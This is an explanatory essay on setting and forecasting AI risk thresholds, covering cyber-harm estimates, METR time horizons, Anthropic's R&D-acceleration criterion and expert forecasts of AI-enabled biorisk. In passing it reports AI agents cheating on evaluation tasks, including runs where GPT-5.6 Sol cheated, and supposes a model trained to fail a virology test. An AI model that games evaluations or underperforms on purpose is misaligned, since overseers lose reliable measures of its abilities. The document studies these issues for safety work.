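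Anterola and colleagues set the success rate for attacks on large companies' networks at 60 per cent because Mythos Preview took over the practice network in 6 of 10 attempts, but that network had no active defenders. When they instead multiply estimates for the separate stages, they get 8.4 per cent. The lower figure would reduce the $67.9 billion total only to about $52 billion, because nearly three-quarters of the total comes from high-volume crime such as phishing and attacks on small firms. A tool that was equally good at phishing but failed the network test every time would still add about $50 billion. The calculation therefore provides little support for using that test as the trigger, and Anterola and colleagues justify their trigger separately.

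The calculation also applies AI's higher success rates only to the attempts that AI adds. For phishing that steals account details, Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10 per cent succeed, each causing $10,000 in harm. They assume AI adds 16 million attempts with a 12 per cent success rate, which cause $19.2 billion in harm. If existing attackers also used AI and their success rate rose to 12 per cent, the total added harm would be $35.2 billion.

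The estimate could also be too high, because it leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. Even if those benefits cancelled all the added harm from high-volume crime, about $18 billion would remain. The conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion a year therefore holds despite fairly large errors. At the lowest baseline, public access adds $13.6 billion, so the guesses about AI's effect would have to be almost 14 times too high for the conclusion to be wrong. The conclusion about vetted users is much less secure. At the highest baseline, the estimate for them is $0.63 billion, which would exceed the $1 billion limit if the guesses about AI's effect were about 1.6 times higher.

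### Why the method gives no number for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that they couldn't produce a defensible number. In cybersecurity, incident data provide at least rough figures for attempts, success rates and losses. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that all three figures are hypothetical. Experts can still estimate them, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against.

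By the rule of three, 30 years without an attack would set an upper limit of about 10 per cent on the yearly probability of one. But a 10 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe would be intolerable, so this limit is far too high to be useful. It also comes from a period when attackers mostly didn't have advanced AI.

No benchmark covers every stage of building a weapon. If one practical stage, such as obtaining materials, has a 1 per cent chance of success, the whole attempt has at most a 1 per cent chance, however much an AI model helps with the other stages. Modellers can't rely on that barrier indefinitely, because laboratory automation may weaken it and an attacker may have more than one way to complete a stage.

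Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to measuring the whole process. Participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. It later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance.

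Anterola and colleagues describe a possible biological threshold. Safeguards would apply if simulations showed that a model doubled an attacker's chance of success and that the increase came from the stages that now stop most attackers. Nobody has published the estimates this would require, although a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem.

### Bayesian networks

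Multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps doesn't use all the available evidence. A company may also have reports of real attacks, and several of its tests may depend on the same underlying ability. Such evidence can be combined in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow shows a direct influence. Each node has a table of its probabilities, given the states of the nodes that point to it.

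Suppose a company is worried about phishing and draws three nodes. The first is whether its model can write highly persuasive scam emails. An arrow runs from it to the second, whether the model passes a persuasion test, and another runs to the third, whether phishing losses rise sharply in the next year. The company makes these estimates:

- The model has the ability with probability 30 per cent.
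- A model with the ability passes the test 90 per cent of the time, and one without it passes 20 per cent of the time.
- Losses rise sharply with probability 40 per cent if the model has the ability, and 10 per cent if it doesn't.

Before the test, the chance of a sharp rise is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability increases to 66 per cent by Bayes' rule, and the chance of a sharp rise increases to about 30 per cent. If it fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to 5 per cent, and the chance of a sharp rise falls to 12 per cent.

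The company can also use later events to revise its estimate. If the model passes the test and losses don't rise sharply in the following year, the chance that it has the ability falls only from 66 to 56 per cent.

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, want to use Bayesian networks to set thresholds for cyber risk. They criticise existing thresholds for relying too much on capability benchmarks and too little on evidence from real attacks. Their networks would combine benchmarks, red-teaming and information about attackers, and analysts would update the probabilities as new evidence came in. They use the example of phishing to show how an analyst could turn descriptions of a threat into measurable variables, but they don't propose a definitive threshold.

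Bayesian networks partly extend the methods above. Murray and colleagues already use simple ones, in which a benchmark score influences several stages. A more complete network could include attackers' skill as a shared cause, which would avoid wrongly treating the stages as independent. But it would need many more estimates. The three-node example needs five probabilities, while a single yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no influences needs up to 1,024. With so little data, most of these estimates would be guesses too.

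### Whether the numbers are too precise

Critics can fairly say that a figure such as $67.9 billion suggests far more knowledge than anyone has. Koessler and colleagues also warn that companies have an incentive to produce low estimates and could use the uncertainty to get the result they want. This would be easy, because small changes to the inputs multiply and each would probably look reasonable by itself. If an assessor lowered seven inputs by a tenth each (five stage probabilities, the number of attempts and the harm per success), the final estimate would fall by more than half (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48).

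Murray and colleagues reply that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model implies that damage will rise tenfold and damage stays the same, researchers know something is wrong and can look for the mistake. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is much harder to refute.

This reply is weaker for smaller effects. An extra $67.9 billion is about 14 per cent of the baseline, which is uncertain by a factor of ten. Comparing such rough estimates wouldn't show whether AI had added 14 per cent or nothing. Researchers who measured damage the same way every year might detect a rise of that size, but they would still have to show that AI caused it.

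The better argument for numbers is that they help assessors see why they disagree. Suppose one team estimates $200 million in added harm and another estimates $2 billion. If one had written only "moderate" and the other only "severe", they would have little to discuss. If they publish their inputs, they may find that they agree on every stage probability and differ only on the number of attackers. They can then look for better evidence on that number, or check whether the decision would be the same under both estimates.

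A company that publishes only its final estimate offers none of these advantages. It should publish every input with its range and source, and say which inputs are guesses. Koessler and colleagues also suggest involving outsiders and having different assessors estimate different stages. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily adjust an estimate to keep the total below the limit.

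## Forecasting capabilities from past trends

A developer needs to estimate roughly when its models will reach a threshold, because better security or a reliable filter can take months to build. The EU Code of Practice requires such an estimate for the next risk tier.

The simplest way to forecast a capability is to assume that it keeps doubling at a steady pace. A model at a quarter of the alert level is two doublings short of it, so it would reach that level in eight months if the capability doubles every four months, or in fourteen if it doubles every seven. A developer that starts now and needs ten months to build its safeguards would finish two months late in the first case and four months early in the second.

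Misjudging the model's present level shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount. If the developer estimates that the model is at a quarter of the alert level when it is really at half, the model will reach that level one doubling time sooner than forecast. An error in the doubling time grows with the length of the forecast, because it recurs with every doubling.

### From training loss to performance

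Forecasts work best for training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and is the logarithm of its perplexity. Developers train a series of small models, measure the loss of each, fit a curve, and read off the value for a model they haven't built. Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls smoothly as models, training data and compute grow. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted this version of the curve:

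loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens should have a loss of about 1.86. Making both ten times larger takes about 100 times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.77, which cuts perplexity from about 6.4 to 5.9. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the curve in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024) and got different constants. With those constants, the same increase lowers the loss from 1.93 to 1.87.

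To forecast whether a larger model could help someone make a pathogen, a developer has to predict the model's loss and then use that loss to predict its performance on relevant tasks. The second prediction is much less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes both steps. The company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute, and it also predicted the model's success on some coding problems. But it found other abilities hard to predict, including performance on one task where larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that task performance followed a simple scaling law in only 39 per cent of the cases examined.

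Training loss also captures less of a model's progress than it used to, because improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

### Combining benchmarks into an index

Forecasters can skip loss altogether and extrapolate test scores, but any one benchmark soon becomes saturated. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the score as

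1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73 per cent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and 12 per cent on one with a difficulty of 170. The computer chooses the values that best fit all the known scores, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. Anterola and colleagues like the index partly because it stays useful as long as some of its benchmarks remain unsaturated.

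Epoch AI estimates that the frontier score on its capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, a developer whose models score 143 and who expects dangerous capabilities at 150 has about six months. Justifying the threshold of 150 is harder, because the index measures general ability and two models with the same score can differ a lot in their knowledge of viruses.

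### The time horizon

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the time horizon is measured.

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length.
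2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.
4. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits an exponential trend, which gives the doubling time.

In a simple version of the curve, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + t ÷ h), where t is the task's length and h is the model's 50 per cent horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore half an hour, two doublings below its 50 per cent horizon. If horizons double every four months, a developer that considers a model dangerous only at 80 per cent success could expect the danger eight months later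 than one that considers it dangerous at 50 per cent.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do whatever a professional does in two hours. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The contractors know as little about each project as a new hire would. METR found that agents do worse on messier work, and it expects horizons for different kinds of work to range over several orders of magnitude.

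### How the forecasts have held up

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends heavily on where the series starts. With Time Horizon 1.1, the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, horizons doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but every 89 days counting only models since 2024. The first rate multiplies horizons by about 3.6 in a year and the second by about 17. A developer at a quarter of its alert level would have 13 months at the slower rate and 6 at the faster one. (Both figures predate a correction that METR made to its analysis in March.)

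The UK's AI Security Institute has had to shorten its estimate too. It first found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every eight months, and later revised this to 4.7 months. Two newer models then did better than either trend predicted.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of developers' compute. There is little sign of a slowdown so far. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. METR published new results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's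 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

These trends mostly cover work that a computer can grade. Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration and found it in three, mainly in programming and mathematics. The fourth showed none, although it had too little early data for a reliable test. METR's November tests included tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new evaluation for AI models. Its staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A forecaster who extrapolated from coding scores would probably predict success at this kind of work too early.

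Measuring the best models is also getting harder. METR warned in May that its estimates of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short. Its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol run from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated. The gap is 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. The November update added much longer tasks to deal with the first problem, but they don't settle how to score cheating.

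Errors in the human times seem to affect the doubling time less than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size shifts a forecast by 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the doubling time is four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger contractors for the harder tasks, which could also bias the doubling time.

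#### Results from inside companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam criticises these forecasts by comparing them with companies' records of their own work. He calculates that extrapolated horizons at 80 per cent success are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI sees internally and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at this success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

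OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough logistic fit to these numbers puts the 50 per cent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling about every five months. But the same fit puts the 80 per cent horizon at 13 minutes in March and only 16 minutes in October, so the agents improved on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

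This calculation rests on two data points per month, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Still, it suggests that Naam is right about the level of real-world ability and about reliable performance, but that the length of tasks agents can complete half the time is growing at close to METR's rate. The 80 per cent figures offer a developer little reassurance about a threat for which one success in two attempts is enough.

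#### When the trend itself changes

An exponential forecast assumes that the doubling time stays constant. METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because METR saw no sign of growth levelling off. A curve that later levels off looks almost exponential at the start, so a good fit can't rule out a slowdown. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its present pace, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research.

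A changing doubling time makes little difference to short-term forecasts. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, two doublings take 7.6 months instead of 8, but ten take 26 months instead of 40. A developer can reasonably use a trend to plan its next set of safeguards, but it shouldn't rely on one to forecast five years ahead.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

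A dangerous ability could jump suddenly even while general ability improves smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects many tasks on which models scored close to chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, evaluators could not predict them from the scores of smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. On a task with a ten-digit answer, a model's chance of getting each digit right might rise steadily from 60 to 70, 80 and 90 per cent. If only a perfect answer counts, its score rises from 0.6 to 3, 11 and 35 per cent, which looks like a sudden gain. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed jumps appeared under two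 metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

Later work partly supported the original claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on several knowledge and mathematics tests stayed at chance until training loss fell below a certain level, even with metrics that give partial credit. So better scoring removes many jumps, but probably not all. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) offers a practical way to get some warning. Small models were given extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and the results were used to predict when it would appear without that training. In the best case, this worked for models with up to four times the compute, which might give a year's warning if compute grows fourfold a year.

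Time horizons can create apparent jumps too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes would seem to jump ahead of the trend.

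Data that omits some models can also mislead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview can look like a single step up from an otherwise unchanged trend if only public models are counted. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they show progress continuing at the faster rate.

Even if every jump came from all-or-nothing scoring, developers would still have a problem, because some harms are all-or-nothing too. A model that completes 31 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack hasn't taken over the network, even if the average number of steps completed has been rising smoothly.

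### A threshold on the rate of progress

The speed of progress can serve as a threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose this for automated AI research, where they see no feasible way to model the steps to harm. Faster progress would leave defenders less time to adapt to every other risk. Their trigger is met when a company's models improve at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. This is roughly OpenAI's wording for its Critical level.

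To apply a rule based on a break in the trend, an assessor needs a measure of progress, a baseline and a test for the break. Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch index as the measure and the slope of each company's own scores in a fixed earlier period as the baseline. The period has to stay fixed because a baseline that included recent models would rise with them, and a gradual acceleration might go undetected. For the test, they divide a new model's gain over an earlier model by the time between the two releases. The earlier model is the latest one released at least three months before the new one, so a company can't escape the rule by releasing a model every few weeks.

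The table applies this to Mythos Preview, using scores that Anterola and colleagues read from a chart by Anthropic. The last row adds a comparison based on the same figures.

| Comparison | Points gained | Days | Points per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
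| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview | 23 | 407 | 20.6 | 1.3 |

The official comparison, with Opus 4.5, gives 2.7, well below the threshold of 5, so Mythos Preview didn't meet the trigger. But its result ranges from 1.3 to 3.3 depending on the starting point. The rule fixes the starting point in advance, which makes assessors consistent, but they can't use it to determine which period best represents the underlying pace.

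The fivefold threshold is also very high. To reach it in three months, Anthropic's models would have to gain about 20 points, more than they gained in the baseline year. A company could progress at three times the old rate for two years, ending up four years ahead of trend, without meeting the trigger.

### Anthropic's twofold criterion

Anthropic sets a lower threshold and adds a condition about the cause. Version 3.2 of its policy, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, applies when the company observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would see without significant AI contributions, and the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Making two years' progress in one puts a company 12 months ahead of trend, as does progressing at five times the usual rate for three months, so Anterola and colleagues treat the two criteria as comparable. According to Cotra's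 *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the July 2026 version compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything in its AI development, by the time it reaches this point. The date it gets there therefore matters, and assessors have disagreed about it all year.

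METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that its conclusion wasn't adequately supported. Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and admitted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

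METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged the speed-up to be "around twice", though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and, with a lot of uncertainty, attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

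Three assessors drew different conclusions from largely the same evidence. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the criterion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review, thinks the company has already met the criterion. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with all three positions. Whether Anthropic has met the criterion depends on how much certainty is required, which the criterion's wording doesn't specify.

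The baseline is just as uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20 per cent higher than the measured one, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR also notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement.

Outsiders can't resolve any of this themselves. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but it doesn't appear to have come out by early December.

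### Whether a rate can give advance warning

A trigger based on measured progress can apply only after progress has sped up, as with DeepMind's acceleration level. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their test is backward-looking, since a new model's score reflects work done before that model could help with research. They call the test conservative for this reason. It is conservative about raising false alarms, but it errs toward missing risks.

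Noise in the scores further delays detection. If a company's models normally improve by 16 points a year and that pace doubles, they will be 4 points ahead of trend after three months. If each score could be wrong by 5 points either way, the difference between two scores could be wrong by about 7, so the company would need more than five months to be sure of the change. By then its models would have made nearly 11 months of progress at the old pace. At Anthropic, the faster growth dates from about October 2025, and METR's assessment appeared 13 months later, although METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the growth at first.

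Anthropic's criterion can in principle apply earlier, because it includes a doubling that the company "expects". Predicting one requires leading indicators, such as how much research AI agents can complete by themselves, and nobody knows how to convert these reliably into a rate of progress. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR regarded as very weak evidence. Even if they were right about their own tasks, the company as a whole would speed up far less. If AI did half the work 12 times as fast, and the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, took as long as before, the overall speed-up would be only 1.85 times.

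A developer could set an alert level below its criterion, for example at 1.5 times the old rate, and begin work on security and monitoring when its models reach that level. Sometimes a single unusually good model would trigger the alert, and the developer would spend some money and staff time on protections it expects to need anyway. If it waited for a clear doubling, it would have to build those protections while its models improved twice as fast.

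## Forecasting harm by expert judgement

Nobody knows of an epidemic started with AI's help, so a developer can't extrapolate from past cases as it can from its models' test scores. Anyone who wants a probability for such an event has to ask experts in pathogens, terrorism or AI.

An ordinary meeting is a bad way to collect experts' estimates. The first person to name a figure pulls the others towards it, and junior staff hesitate to contradict their boss. People may also be answering different questions without noticing, for example if one expert counts only deliberate attacks and another includes laboratory accidents. Structured procedures reduce these problems by setting the exact wording of each question, collecting estimates privately and combining them by a rule, but they can't supply facts that none of the experts has.

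Combining forecasts seems to make them more accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people who did very well in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The group's median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which is roughly the gap between a typical participant and one in the top sixth.

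### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends the experts the same questions, and each answers privately. The facilitator then sends back a summary, usually the median and the middle half of the estimates, with anonymous reasons for the unusually high and low ones. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the estimates stop changing much.

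In *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The highest answer was 100 times the lowest at first, but only about twice the lowest by the end. Nobody could check the answers, though, and experts may move towards the middle because the reasons given persuade them or because they dislike standing out.

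The IDEA protocol lets experts talk to each other. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) describes four steps:

1. Investigate. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.
2. Discuss. The facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names, and the experts compare their evidence and check that they understand the question in the same way. They don't have to agree.
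3. Estimate. Each expert privately gives a second set of values.
4. Aggregate. The facilitator combines the second estimates, usually as a simple average.

*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers of the 2022 tournament put questions about catastrophes from engineered pathogens in a separate survey, rather than the main contest, because discussing them might have revealed dangerous information.

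Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The analyst writes perhaps 10 to 20 "seed" questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows the answers but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, with a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance that the true answer is lower. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers to 20 questions should fall into those ranges in numbers close to 1, 9, 9 and 1.

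The expert's calibration score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would be at least this far off by chance alone. The information score is higher when the expert gives narrower ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff such as 0.05.

Here is an invented example in which three experts estimate the yearly probability of an AI-assisted attack.

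| Expert | True answers in the four parts | Calibration | Information | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 83% | 0.1% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 17% | 0.5% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2 | 0% | 3% |

The same expert answers give a combined estimate of 1.2 per cent with equal weights, about 0.17 per cent with Cooke's weights, and 0.5 per cent with the median. A company that had promised to add safeguards at 1 per cent would therefore have to add them if it used equal weights, but not if it used either of the other two methods.

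Some evidence supports performance weights. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke compared them with equal weights on seed questions they hadn't used to set the weights. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies on an index that combines accuracy and information, mainly because they gave narrower ranges, though equal weights were slightly better calibrated. The comparison is also weak evidence about questions unlike the seeds. If the seed questions were about hospital infections and expert C had spent 20 years studying terrorist groups, ignoring C could be a serious mistake.

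### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best AI model in their sample. A forecaster who always gave the correct answer a probability of 68 per cent would score about the same.

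A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 per cent to each of 50 events and 10 of them happen. A colleague might give 80 per cent to 10 of the same events, of which 8 happen, and 5 per cent to the other 40, of which 2 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the colleague has a better Brier score, 0.07 compared with 0.16.

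Neither measure is much use for an event expected once in a century. If the true yearly probability is 1 per cent, a forecaster who says 0.1 per cent will get a better score in a year without the event than one who correctly says 1 per cent (0.000001 instead of 0.0001). There is a 90 per cent chance of ten such years in a row. Even averaged over all possible outcomes, the two scores differ by less than 1 per cent. If the event were in fact ten times rarer, it would take about 330 years without it before the evidence favoured 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by 20 to 1.

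Forecasters can be tested on questions that resolve soon, but the 2022 tournament gives little support to the hope that those who do well are also better at judging rare disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Good short-term forecasters weren't consistently more or less worried than bad ones. So a company can't yet use short-term accuracy to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe about a catastrophe. The same doubt applies to Cooke's weights if the seed questions are much easier to check than the question of interest.

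### A study of AI and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises what it calls the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. The Institute surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

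The forecasters estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached a particular capability by early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems in troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

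The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent without assuming any new capability and at 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists. The estimate rose by similar amounts for several other capabilities, and the generalists' answers were much like the experts'.

The experts in the study also forecast how safeguards would change the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert expected a risk of 1.25 per cent. This fell to 0.4 per cent if developers kept the weights of their most capable models private and protected those models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and if companies that sell synthetic DNA screened their customers and orders.

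Most participants had not expected AI to match the virologists until after 2030. When the Institute ran the test with the research organisation SecureBio, it found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. AI had probably also reached another of the capabilities, strong performance on long-form questions about making biological threats.

### Linking a threshold to a risk

Estimates such as the 1.5 per cent are conditional forecasts of how likely a harm is if a model passes a given test, so they could connect a capability threshold with a risk threshold. If a company accepted at most an extra 0.5 percentage points of yearly epidemic risk, a model that let half of non-experts make influenza would exceed the limit, since it adds 0.95 points. With both safeguards, it would add only 0.1 points. But the company can't make DNA suppliers screen their orders, so it couldn't rely on the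 lower figure unless governments acted too.

A conditional forecast can also reflect more than the effects of the capability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of a forecast about the economy if the Democrats win an election. A bad economy might be the reason they win, so a gloomy forecast wouldn't show that electing them harms the economy. Similarly, experts who imagined AI matching virologists years ahead of schedule may have inferred that AI was advancing quickly in general, and that inference could account for part of the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. If so, a developer that trained its model to fail the virology test would reduce the risk by less than the full 1.2 percentage points.

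The original 0.3 per cent is an average over futures with and without the capability. If a forecaster thought there was a 10 per cent chance of the capability, the risk without it would have to be (0.3 − 0.1 × 1.5) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.17 per cent. At a 20 per cent chance, it would have to be zero. Nobody could consistently hold both estimates and think the capability more than 20 per cent likely by early 2026. (The medians of a group don't have to fit together this neatly, because they can come from different people.)

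Taken literally, the forecasts imply that experts should have raised their estimate to about 1.5 per cent once o3 had matched the virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after that result, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The later survey used a slightly broader definition, which included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps the first panel overestimated how much the test mattered, the second gave too little weight to the result, or the two groups simply held different views. A threshold based on the earlier conditional forecast would have treated o3 as raising the risk fivefold, an increase that does not appear in the later panel's estimate.

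#### Forecasts about the laboratory trial

The second survey was mainly about the Cambridge trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI. Before the results came out, the forecasters predicted how many participants would complete all three core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
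| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

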